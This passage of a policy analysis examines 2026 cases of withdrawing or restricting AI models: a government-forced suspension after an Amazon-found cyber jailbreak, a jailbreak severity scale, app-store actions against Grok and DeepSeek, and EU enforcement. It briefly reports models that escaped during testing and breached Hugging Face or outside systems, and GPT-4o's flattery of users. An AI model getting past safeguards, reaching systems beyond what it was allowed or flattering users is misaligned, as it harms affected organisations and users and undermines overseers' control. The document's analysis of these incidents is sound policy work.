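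Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, said the least. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask cloud providers about security risks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised the problem on a call about something else. Both accounts may be true. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve it and that the latest safeguards further reduced the risk of misuse. Herzog did not discuss whether the original finding had justified removing the model.

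The main dispute is whether Anthropic refused to act or had no chance to. Ninety minutes is enough to switch a model off but not to train and test a new classifier, so "fix or withdraw" left only withdrawal, at least for the time being. But Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 down for a weekend while it discussed the finding, and it chose instead to argue that the finding was minor.

### Whether the finding justified the measure

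The argument for the government rests on Anthropic's own judgement that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily get past those safeguards, the public version is dangerous too, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out. Officials had known about the bypass for only a day and could not tell how extensive it was. Waiting risked irreversible harm, such as a successful attack on a bank, whereas they could lift a suspension later.

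The bypass produced much less alarming results. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit, so attackers could already get this help elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic chose the models for the comparison and gave Moussouris the report, so neither check was fully independent.

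Anthropic's comparison shows that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but the same technique might have unlocked something worse if the researchers had kept going. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would be a much better reason for haste, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

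The order was also badly matched to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, which would not stop an American criminal, and it removed the model for everybody only because Anthropic could not apply the order as written. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for publicly available AI services. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted, told CyberScoop that they need a transparent process with clear rules.

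A pause of a few days would have been defensible while CAISI tried the technique on Fable 5 and weaker models. The public evidence does not support keeping the model offline for 18 days. Secret evidence might support it, but then the government should at least have told Anthropic what it was.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

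An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for example if there is no quick fix, but can't lower.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline.

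| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations and agents' tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
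| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is accurate, the draft scale would rate the finding CJS-0 or close to it. Anthropic wrote the scale just after the dispute and has an obvious interest in this result, but the underlying rule is sensible. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then could have been very serious. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same answer from a model would add nothing.

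Under this rule, if all developers release models that are better at hacking, the same jailbreak gets a lower score because attackers have more alternatives, even though the total danger has grown. Someone needs to track the rising baseline separately, because a single developer won't and a score for a single jailbreak doesn't measure it.

The scale also does not specify who assigns the scores. The ban on lowering a level does little if the developer picks the scores that set it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the severity. Responses would range from blocking the technique to ending public access, with a middle option of limiting access to people who have verified their identity. Anthropic promises to start reducing the harm immediately in the most severe cases, but does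 not commit to taking the model offline. The best arrangement would probably combine Anthropic's more detailed criteria with outside assessors.

Assessors also need people to report the problems they find. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomes this but notes that submitters are not paid and that the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons. It adds that most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

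### Open weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5, retrain its classifier and restore access to the model because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The security company F5 contrasts this with V3.2, an older open-weight model on which a known jailbreak still works. People who want the flawed version can keep it even if the developer publishes a corrected one.

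Developers of open-weight models can still stage a rollout, but only before they publish the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Each of OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 releases was irreversible, but they gave it evidence for deciding whether to release the largest model. Either way, the final decision to publish weights needs much better evidence than any decision about a hosted model, and announcing a date in advance makes it harder to decide against release.

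### Customers come to depend on a model

Fable 5 was public for only three days before it was removed, but the British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. French politicians called for European control over AI so that another country could not "unplug" them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the models, including software that automatically adopts the latest version. It also warned that switching to another model might require new checks.

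Consumers can become attached too. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users felt they had lost a friend.

Withdrawing a model therefore becomes harder with every week it is in use, while evidence about its faults accumulates slowly. This tempts governments to act early on thin evidence and developers to delay until withdrawal seems unthinkable. Keeping the previous model running makes the choice easier. Anthropic's customers could move to Claude Opus 4.8 on the night of June 12, and Willison received an error message with instructions to do so.

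### Slow harms pass every stage

A trial that lasts two weeks can't reveal harm that takes two months to develop, however many people are in it. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But a developer running a short trial would see only that its heaviest users kept coming back, and could easily count them as its most satisfied.

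A developer could keep a small group of users on the old model for several months after a launch and compare their wellbeing with everyone else's. This would not protect the first users of the new model, but it would help separate the model's effects from problems people already had. The developer would also have to ask users about their wellbeing, which costs more to measure than daily use and is less flattering.

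### Rivals may not wait

Holding a model back from the public does little if someone else releases a similar one, so Glasswing's partners have a limited head start, which is valuable only for flaws that defenders fix in that time. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, as UK AISI estimated, attackers could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview for free between August and November 2026, or a little later if the estimate was too low.

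Competition also makes the third condition, that the developer will stop, less likely to hold. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, but indicated that it would not pause alone. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competitive pressure. He told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A product manager with that target has a strong reason to approve an update that makes people come back more often.

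### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI argues that developers can learn some things only from deployment, including subtle problems, such as a change in tone, and new ways people use the product. For instance, OpenAI says it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the GPT-4o update. A developer that had not foreseen this use would not have written the right test for it. OpenAI does not make this argument about severe risks it already knows about, which it says it tests extensively before launch.

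The GPT-4o case gives the argument some support. Within a weekend, users identified a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. Lessons from this and other cases also seem to have improved later models. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

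But OpenAI's staff had already noticed the flattery before the model reached 500 million users. Its researchers had also worried in 2020 about the more general danger to emotionally vulnerable people, some of whom relied on a chatbot app built on its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". For much of 2025, OpenAI also did not search conversations for signs of distress, so it learned less from deployment than it could have.

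Gradual deployment works well for finding faults that are visible, mild and easy to reverse. To find them, a developer should start with volunteers who know what they are testing, then move to a small share of users, and measure more than whether people like the result. Gradual deployment is a poor way to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, because the first clear evidence might be a real attack.

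## App stores as gatekeepers

Apple and Google can keep an app off most phones. iPhone owners get nearly all their apps from Apple's App Store, and most Android users outside China rely on Google Play. Both companies review apps before listing them, but their reviewers look at the app, and most of the dangers that safety evaluators test for come from the model behind it.

### What the stores check

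Apple reviews every app and every update. Its *App Review Guidelines* require developers to submit a finished app with a working demo account and keep their servers running during the review, so a reviewer can try a chatbot much as a user would. The guidelines ban pornography and content that encourages violence, among other things. Chatbots may run outside the app's own code, but the developer must make sure they follow the rules. The developer must also filter objectionable material, let users report it and respond promptly to reports. An app needs the user's permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI.

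Some narrower products face stricter rules. A drug dosage calculator, for example, must come from an approved source such as the drug's manufacturer or a hospital. A general chatbot may answer the same dosage question, but the guidelines have no matching rule for it.

Apple tightened its rules in October 2026. Apps must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. A new rule, 2.5.19, restates an older ban on misrepresenting an app during review and changing it after approval. By January 12, 2027, developers must declare whether their app includes a virtual companion that offers sexual or romantic content. Apps that include one receive a minimum age rating of 18. The age rating depends on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire.

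According to Apple's *App Review*, 90% of reviews take less than 24 hours. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) reports that submissions in 2026 waited about 6 to 15 hours on average and then spent one or two hours in review. Apple needs this speed because developers send it well over 1,000 submissions an hour, according to a remark by Tim Cook, then its chief executive, in 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines*. Over 40% of unresolved problems concern completeness, such as crashes and placeholder text.

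Google's rules are more specific about AI. Its *AI-Generated Content* policy requires developers to prevent their apps from generating banned material and to let users report offensive answers without leaving the app. Its examples of violations include sexual deepfakes, encouragement of self-harm and malicious code. The policy does not cover email or other productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, or apps that only summarise material that AI did not generate.

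Google leaves the testing to developers. In June 2024 it encouraged them to test their AI features rigorously and guard against manipulative prompts, according to 9to5Google (2024). Google publishes no target for review times, and Choicely reports that some accounts may wait seven days or longer.

### Why app review does not evaluate the model

Apple bars apps from downloading code that changes their features. But a chatbot's model usually runs on the developer's computers and sends the phone only text or images, so the developer can replace the model without submitting a new version of the app. Apple's guidelines don't mention such changes. Rule 2.5.19 might cover a much more capable model if Apple read it broadly, but Apple's announcement is about developers who hide what an app does.

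Even a reviewer who saw the final model could learn little about it in an hour or two. If the reviewer tried 30 prompts and got no harmful answers, the model could still fail up to about 10% of the time, by the rule of three. The reviewer also wouldn't have access to a version without safeguards, which some outside evaluators get.

Dishonest developers exploit the same gap. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of apps that posed as tools such as photo editors and language tutors but could make sexual images from users' photos. When someone installed one, a server selected whether to show the ordinary or the explicit version. One trigger for the explicit version seems to have been arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms, so a reviewer who opened the app normally would see only the ordinary one.

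The research group AI Forensics traced 444 apps to the network, though not all were in the stores at once. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that 27 were still in Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on September 11. Apple said the apps had followed its rules at review and that the developers had changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19 of them after WIRED supplied the network's web addresses. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED asked.

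App review could catch some of this deception in advance, so the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) is slightly too pessimistic when he argues, in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, that it can punish it only after the fact. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics found the hidden switch by taking an app's code apart, and a store could do the same for apps that load their interface from the web. Apple also says it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers last year. But inspecting an app's code would not show how a model on a remote server will answer later.

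### The Berlin notice about DeepSeek

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the EU's legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU, did not comply. On June 27, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

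The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) objected that DeepSeek stored chats, uploaded files and location data in China, where the authorities have extensive access to companies' data and users lack enforceable rights. The complaint did not concern the safety of the model's answers.

Anyone can send an Article 16 notice. The store must consider it promptly, carefully and objectively and tell the sender what it decides, but it does not have to remove the app. The liability rules put pressure on the store to act, because a platform is normally not liable for illegal content only if it doesn't know about it. A notice counts as giving it that knowledge if a diligent company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination.

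Unlike an image of child abuse, Kamp's complaint probably did not meet that test. In an article summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, law professor Theodore Christakis argues that DeepSeek may not have made a "transfer". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a foreign company that collects data directly from users does not transfer it in the legal sense. Kamp's notice also describes DeepSeek passing data to Chinese processors, which might count as a transfer even if the collection did not. A store would need a specialist lawyer to settle this, which supports Christakis's view that the notice was the wrong tool.

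The app was still available in August. Google said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied, according to the news site Pulse-Z. It is unclear what happened to the notice after that.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it in its own app or within the social network X. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which then spread on X.

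The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published the best available estimates of the number of sexualised images on January 22, and a letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cites both. The Times estimated that the number reached the millions within days. Both estimates cover X, so they probably leave out images that people made in the Grok app and kept or shared elsewhere.

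On January 9 Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores immediately and keep them out until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, made in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads (a press release from Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

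Apple made no public comment, but it had found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines and had demanded plans for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After another round, it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's again and warned that it could remove the Grok app. It later approved a new version of Grok, which it considered substantially improved.

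Apple described these exchanges in a letter to the three senators on January 30, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. The public found out only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter.

Sexualised images from Grok seem to have become much less common on X, but NBC News found that Grok could still make similar ones when users changed their prompts. X said that it strictly prohibits such images and has extensive safeguards. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* says Apple instigated xAI's changes, which may overstate Apple's role, because lawmakers and advocacy groups were also publicly pressuring xAI at the time.

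In June Apple added a similar procedure to its rules. When it finds banned content in an app, it asks the developer to remove the content and submit a plan to improve. Apple may remove the app if the response is inadequate, or immediately for "egregious or repeated behavior", according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

### How long the harm and the responses lasted

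| | DeepSeek in Germany | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged harm | Users' data sent to China | Sexualised images of real people |
| Pace of harm | Continuous while people used the app | Millions of images within days |
| Formal or public request to the stores | June 27, 2025 | January 9, 2026 |
| Known response | By August, Google had refused and Apple had not replied | By January 30, Apple had rejected two versions of Grok and apparently approved a third |
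| When the public learned of the dispute | June 27, from the commissioner | January, but Apple's role only in April |
| Remaining problem | App still available in August 2025 | Similar images still possible in April 2026 |

In Germany, most of the delay came before the stores were involved. Kamp's notice came 158 days after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, including the 52 days that Kamp's office waited for DeepSeek to comply. Even if both stores had removed the app that day, German users would already have sent it five months of conversations.

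Apple moved much faster with Grok, apparently finishing within 21 days of the senators' letter. That was still slow for a tool that could produce millions of images in days. Apple could have suspended the Grok app during negotiations and restored it once xAI fixed the problem. A suspension would have put more pressure on xAI, but it would have done little to stop the images directly. Delisting normally prevents new downloads but doesn't disable installed copies, and X users could also reach Grok through a web browser.

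### The argument for using the stores

Regulators have thousands of app developers to watch but only two main mobile stores. A store can delist an app within hours, while a court case may take years. Stores can also act against developers whom regulators struggle to reach. Kamp could not make DeepSeek comply, and a fine has little effect on a company that won't pay it. The notices, however, went to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which both operate under EU law. heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* notes that regulators normally punish data protection violations with fines and that a block would have been new.

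The Grok case shows that a store's threat can work. Apple rejected xAI's submissions without a court order, and xAI came back with changes each time. It helped that people could recognise the harm, an AI tool undressing strangers in images, without a legal opinion or a 20-day evaluation.

The DeepSeek case supports the argument less. The stores had the power to act against an absent developer, but they didn't use it when a notice left the decision to them. Christakis accepts that regulators have a real problem with uncooperative companies that have no base in the EU. As a last resort, he proposes a binding order under Article 9 of the same law. The recipient can challenge such an order in court. A public authority would then make the decision and have to defend it, and the store would carry it out.

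### Private companies as judges

Christakis mainly worries that notices like Kamp's turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated privacy disputes. Google's refusal was defensible for that reason, although it meant that, for the time being, Google's lawyers decided the matter instead of a court.

Outcomes may also differ between countries. The South Korean stores stopped offering DeepSeek's app from February to late April 2025, whereas the German stores were still offering it weeks after Kamp's notice. Different national laws can justify such differences, but they are harder to justify within the EU, where Italy's regulator had already acted against DeepSeek under the same data protection law that Kamp was applying. If stores decide each notice separately, an app could be removed in one member state and remain available in another without any court explaining why.

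The stores' rules are often vague. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, says he deliberately kept the guidelines "gray" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not exploit the exact wording. He now thinks reviewers use this freedom badly. In posts that Tsai quotes, he describes an AI photo developer whose termination notice cited no app, date or screenshot. He also says Apple's reviewers have been closing accounts themselves since about mid-2026, a decision that a separate fraud team used to make. Developers can appeal a rejected app to an App Review Board, which Apple runs.

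By contrast, xAI got several chances to fix Grok. That was probably the better procedure, since it led to changes and let legitimate users keep a working product. But it is hard to trust a store as a safety regulator when it negotiates with a famous company and expels a small one without explanation.

### Commercial interests and political pressure

Google develops Gemini, which competes with DeepSeek and Grok, and Apple has its own AI assistant, Siri. When Apple began requiring apps to get users' consent before sharing personal data with third-party AI, it was preparing a new Siri that would rely partly on Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. The rule protects users, but it also adds a step for Apple's competitors.

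A store can also have a financial reason to keep a harmful app. Apple takes a commission on subscriptions sold through its store, so it would lose income by removing a popular chatbot. In the German case, Google refused to remove a competitor, which suggests that the fear that stores will use safety as an excuse to remove rivals is not always justified. Apple's motives in keeping Grok are harder to judge because the company disclosed little at the time.

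Politicians can exploit the stores' power too. The three senators complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators described this reporting as lawful. They were also asking for an app to be removed without a court order, though for a much better reason. If officials can get an app removed by phone or letter, they can suppress a lawful app without having to defend the decision before a judge. Stores should at least publish these requests and how they responded.

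### Ways around a store

In its guidelines, Apple refers developers who dislike its rules to the open web. In the EU, developers can also distribute iPhone apps from their own websites or through other marketplaces. Apple checks these apps against fewer rules. In the February 2026 version of the guidelines, most of the rules on objectionable content and the rule on moderating users' content did not apply to these apps. In October Apple made clear that it would block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation even when they are distributed in these ways.

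Other companies can also offer a model in their own apps, either by paying to use the developer's API or by running its open weights themselves. Whether this defeats the purpose of a removal depends on the harm the removal was meant to prevent. If a European company ran R1 on its own servers, its users' chats would not have to go to China, which could solve the problem Kamp raised. But if regulators wanted to remove DeepSeek because R1 helped people make weapons, people could still get the same help from another company's copy.

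Stores are therefore most useful against harms that depend on convenience. Earlier in 2026, researchers found about 38 "nudify" apps in the two stores, with 483 million downloads in total (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Downloads overstate the number of users, but many of those users probably would not have looked for the same tool on an obscure website, whereas someone planning a cyberattack would.

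### A narrower role for the stores

Apple and Google could make existing model evaluations easier to find, since doing their own would take far more time and different staff. Apple already asks developers of medical apps to submit a link to any regulatory clearance. It could also ask chatbot developers to name the model they use, link to any outside safety evaluation, and update the entry when they change the model. A developer might link to a flattering benchmark, so the entry should also state the kind of evaluation and the version tested. This wouldn't delay a launch, and users would know from an empty entry that nobody outside the company had published a test.

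An app store should quickly suspend an app or feature that is causing obvious and spreading harm, as Grok was, and publish its reason. If the harm depends on a disputed point of law, as with DeepSeek, the store should wait for a binding order that both it and the developer can appeal.

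## Jurisdiction over a developer who does not cooperate

An order to correct or withdraw a model is useful only if someone has to obey it. Many people use models whose developers have no staff, property or bank account in their country. Regulators there may be unable to enforce even a good law against those developers.

### Degrees of non-engagement

A developer that does not cooperate may refuse evaluators or regulators access, withhold information or not reply. Silence is the hardest to deal with, because the regulator can't tell whether anyone has read its letter. In a mild version of this in the EU, some developers stayed out of voluntary talks with the European Commission's AI Office, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

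A developer can also reply that the regulator has no authority over it, as DeepSeek told Italy in January 2025. The regulator then at least has a legal argument to answer. Other developers accept the law and answer regulators' letters but give outsiders no early access, so outside testing starts only when the public begins using the model. A developer may also give one government's testers early access while withholding the model from another's, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

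The same company can behave differently towards different authorities. Within three weeks of rejecting Italy's authority, DeepSeek was working with South Korea's regulator.

### Grounds for claiming authority

A local office is the simplest ground for applying a country's law to a foreign company, because officials can inspect the office, question its staff and seize the company's money. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so each national authority could open its own case, which allowed Berlin's commissioner to act against the app, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek*.

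A state can also claim authority over a company that targets its people. Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, whether or not those people pay. Regulators look for signs of targeting, such as the use of a local language or currency, and a website that is merely accessible from the EU is not enough. These signs are hard to apply to a free chatbot, because it will answer in Italian even if its developer never meant to offer it in Italy.

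Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, who receives official letters and keeps documents available. This makes it easier for a government to use authority it already claims, but a company that ignores the rest of the law can also fail to appoint a representative.

International lawyers separate the authority to make a rule from the ability to enforce it. In the classic case, the *Lotus* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Italy can therefore fine a company in Hangzhou, but Italian officials can't search its offices without China's permission, and Chinese courts need not collect the money. To enforce the fine, Italy would have to find assets within its reach, such as a subsidiary or a payment from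 an Italian customer, or rely on the company's wish to do business in Italy later.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On January 28, 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, the Italian data protection authority wrote to the two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot and gave them 20 days to reply. Its questions, listed in Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), included what personal data the companies collected, from which sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

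The companies answered the next day, according to the order that followed, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On January 30 the authority found that the app had gone from both stores but the website still worked in Italy, and concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people there. It declared the companies' use of Italians' data unlawful and ordered them to stop immediately. The order rests on Article 58(2)(f), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The violations included the companies' failure to explain what they did with the data, a privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of an EU representative.

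The authority had the better argument about the market, because the company had just removed its app from Italian stores, which means the app had been available there. However, a small firm that listed its app worldwide by default might not have thought of this as entering Italy.

The order came two days after the first question and on the same day as the first outside safety results for a DeepSeek model. The authority could move this fast because it only had to read a letter and a privacy policy and look at a website, not test a model.

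The order had less effect on use than the word "block", which news reports used, suggests. The app was already gone when the order was issued, but people with an account could still log in that day. DeepSeek was also restricting new registrations because of what it described as large-scale attacks on its service. The order bound DeepSeek, not Italian internet providers, so it was up to DeepSeek to carry it out. The authority could threaten fines and a criminal penalty if DeepSeek did not comply, but both would have been hard to impose on people in China.

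### South Korea's suspension and DeepSeek's return

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced an investigation into DeepSeek on February 7, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek*. The following week, DeepSeek appointed legal representatives in the country and acknowledged that it had partly neglected Korean data protection law (The Edge Malaysia, 2025).

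New downloads of the DeepSeek app in South Korea stopped at 6 p.m. on February 15. Digital Policy Alert calls the measure an order, but Apostol, in *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea*, describes it as following the regulator's recommendation under the Personal Information Protection Act. "Recommendation" seems more accurate, because DeepSeek was to decide when to resume downloads, once it met Korean standards. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available. The regulator asked users not to enter personal information.

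During the inspection, DeepSeek introduced an opt-out on March 17, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). On April 10 it stopped sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a Chinese cloud company. The regulator published its findings on April 24. It said DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

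Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. By then, DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

DeepSeek has not explained why it treated the two regulators differently, but their different demands probably mattered. Italy's authority found DeepSeek's quick reply wholly insufficient, according to Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and issued an immediate order with no stated conditions for lifting it. South Korea's regulator asked for a pause and offered a way to resume service. Accepting the GDPR in Italy would also have meant accepting it in 26 other countries, including its limits on sending data to China, while an agreement with South Korea covered one country. Timing may also have mattered, because by mid-February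 DeepSeek had had two more weeks to find lawyers.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Italy relied on privacy law partly because the EU had no rules in force for the models themselves. The EU's AI Act now imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as 高雅 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report.

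The Act covers any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Its preamble counts direct downloads as one way of doing so, which brings in most open-weight models. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing the model on the market. The representative must keep the technical documents available and cooperate with the AI Office. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission would then have no representative in the EU to deal with.

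Open-weight models are exempt from Article 54 if their licence is free and open, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By DeepSeek's published figures, each token of training text used 37 billion weights of V3, the model on which it built R1, and the training text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that comes to

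6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or a third of the threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 probably did not triple the total. So one of the best-known models from a developer with no EU office would probably not have needed a representative, unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic risk because of its abilities. R1 also came out before August 2025, and the Act as passed in 2024 gave such models until August 2027 to comply.

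The Commission has four main powers over these developers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and require access to do so. It can use this power if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require changes, or tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
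- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any company with turnover below €500 million.

Nothing in the Act makes a developer wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a model can still reach most of its users before the Commission has examined it. Summaries of the Commission's powers sometimes make them sound like review before release. For example, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release.

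### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets them as a sign that the office expects developers to have prepared their documents and appointed a representative. This interpretation benefits Mätzler's firm, which acts as a representative for such developers, but Article 54 supports it.

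The Commission confirmed on September 1 that more than 30 developers had received requests. According to TIC's en la Web, one set of requests covered the safety of the most advanced models and the other covered copyright and transparency. The second set went particularly to developers that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission was therefore at least trying to reach the developers least inclined to cooperate.

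On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by late November the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall.

The AI Office asked OpenAI about its models' breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations' systems. It had judged the documents the two American companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The hardest legal question so far is whether the Act covers these incidents, and legal experts disagree. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models escaped during testing. But its preamble calls for developers to manage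 systemic risks over a model's whole life, and a duty that began only at launch would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics have questioned the Commission's pace and resources. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The AI Omnibus, which later amended the Act, did not delay the Commission's powers, but it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that make explicit images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026.

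None of this has yet tested the Act on a developer with no presence in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and many European customers, so a fine or a recall would hurt them. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe would lose much less from either.

### American models and British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to a Politico report of September 24 that Stan (2026) summarises in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's stated reason was "Because they're American companies", and the official called this the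 policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access.

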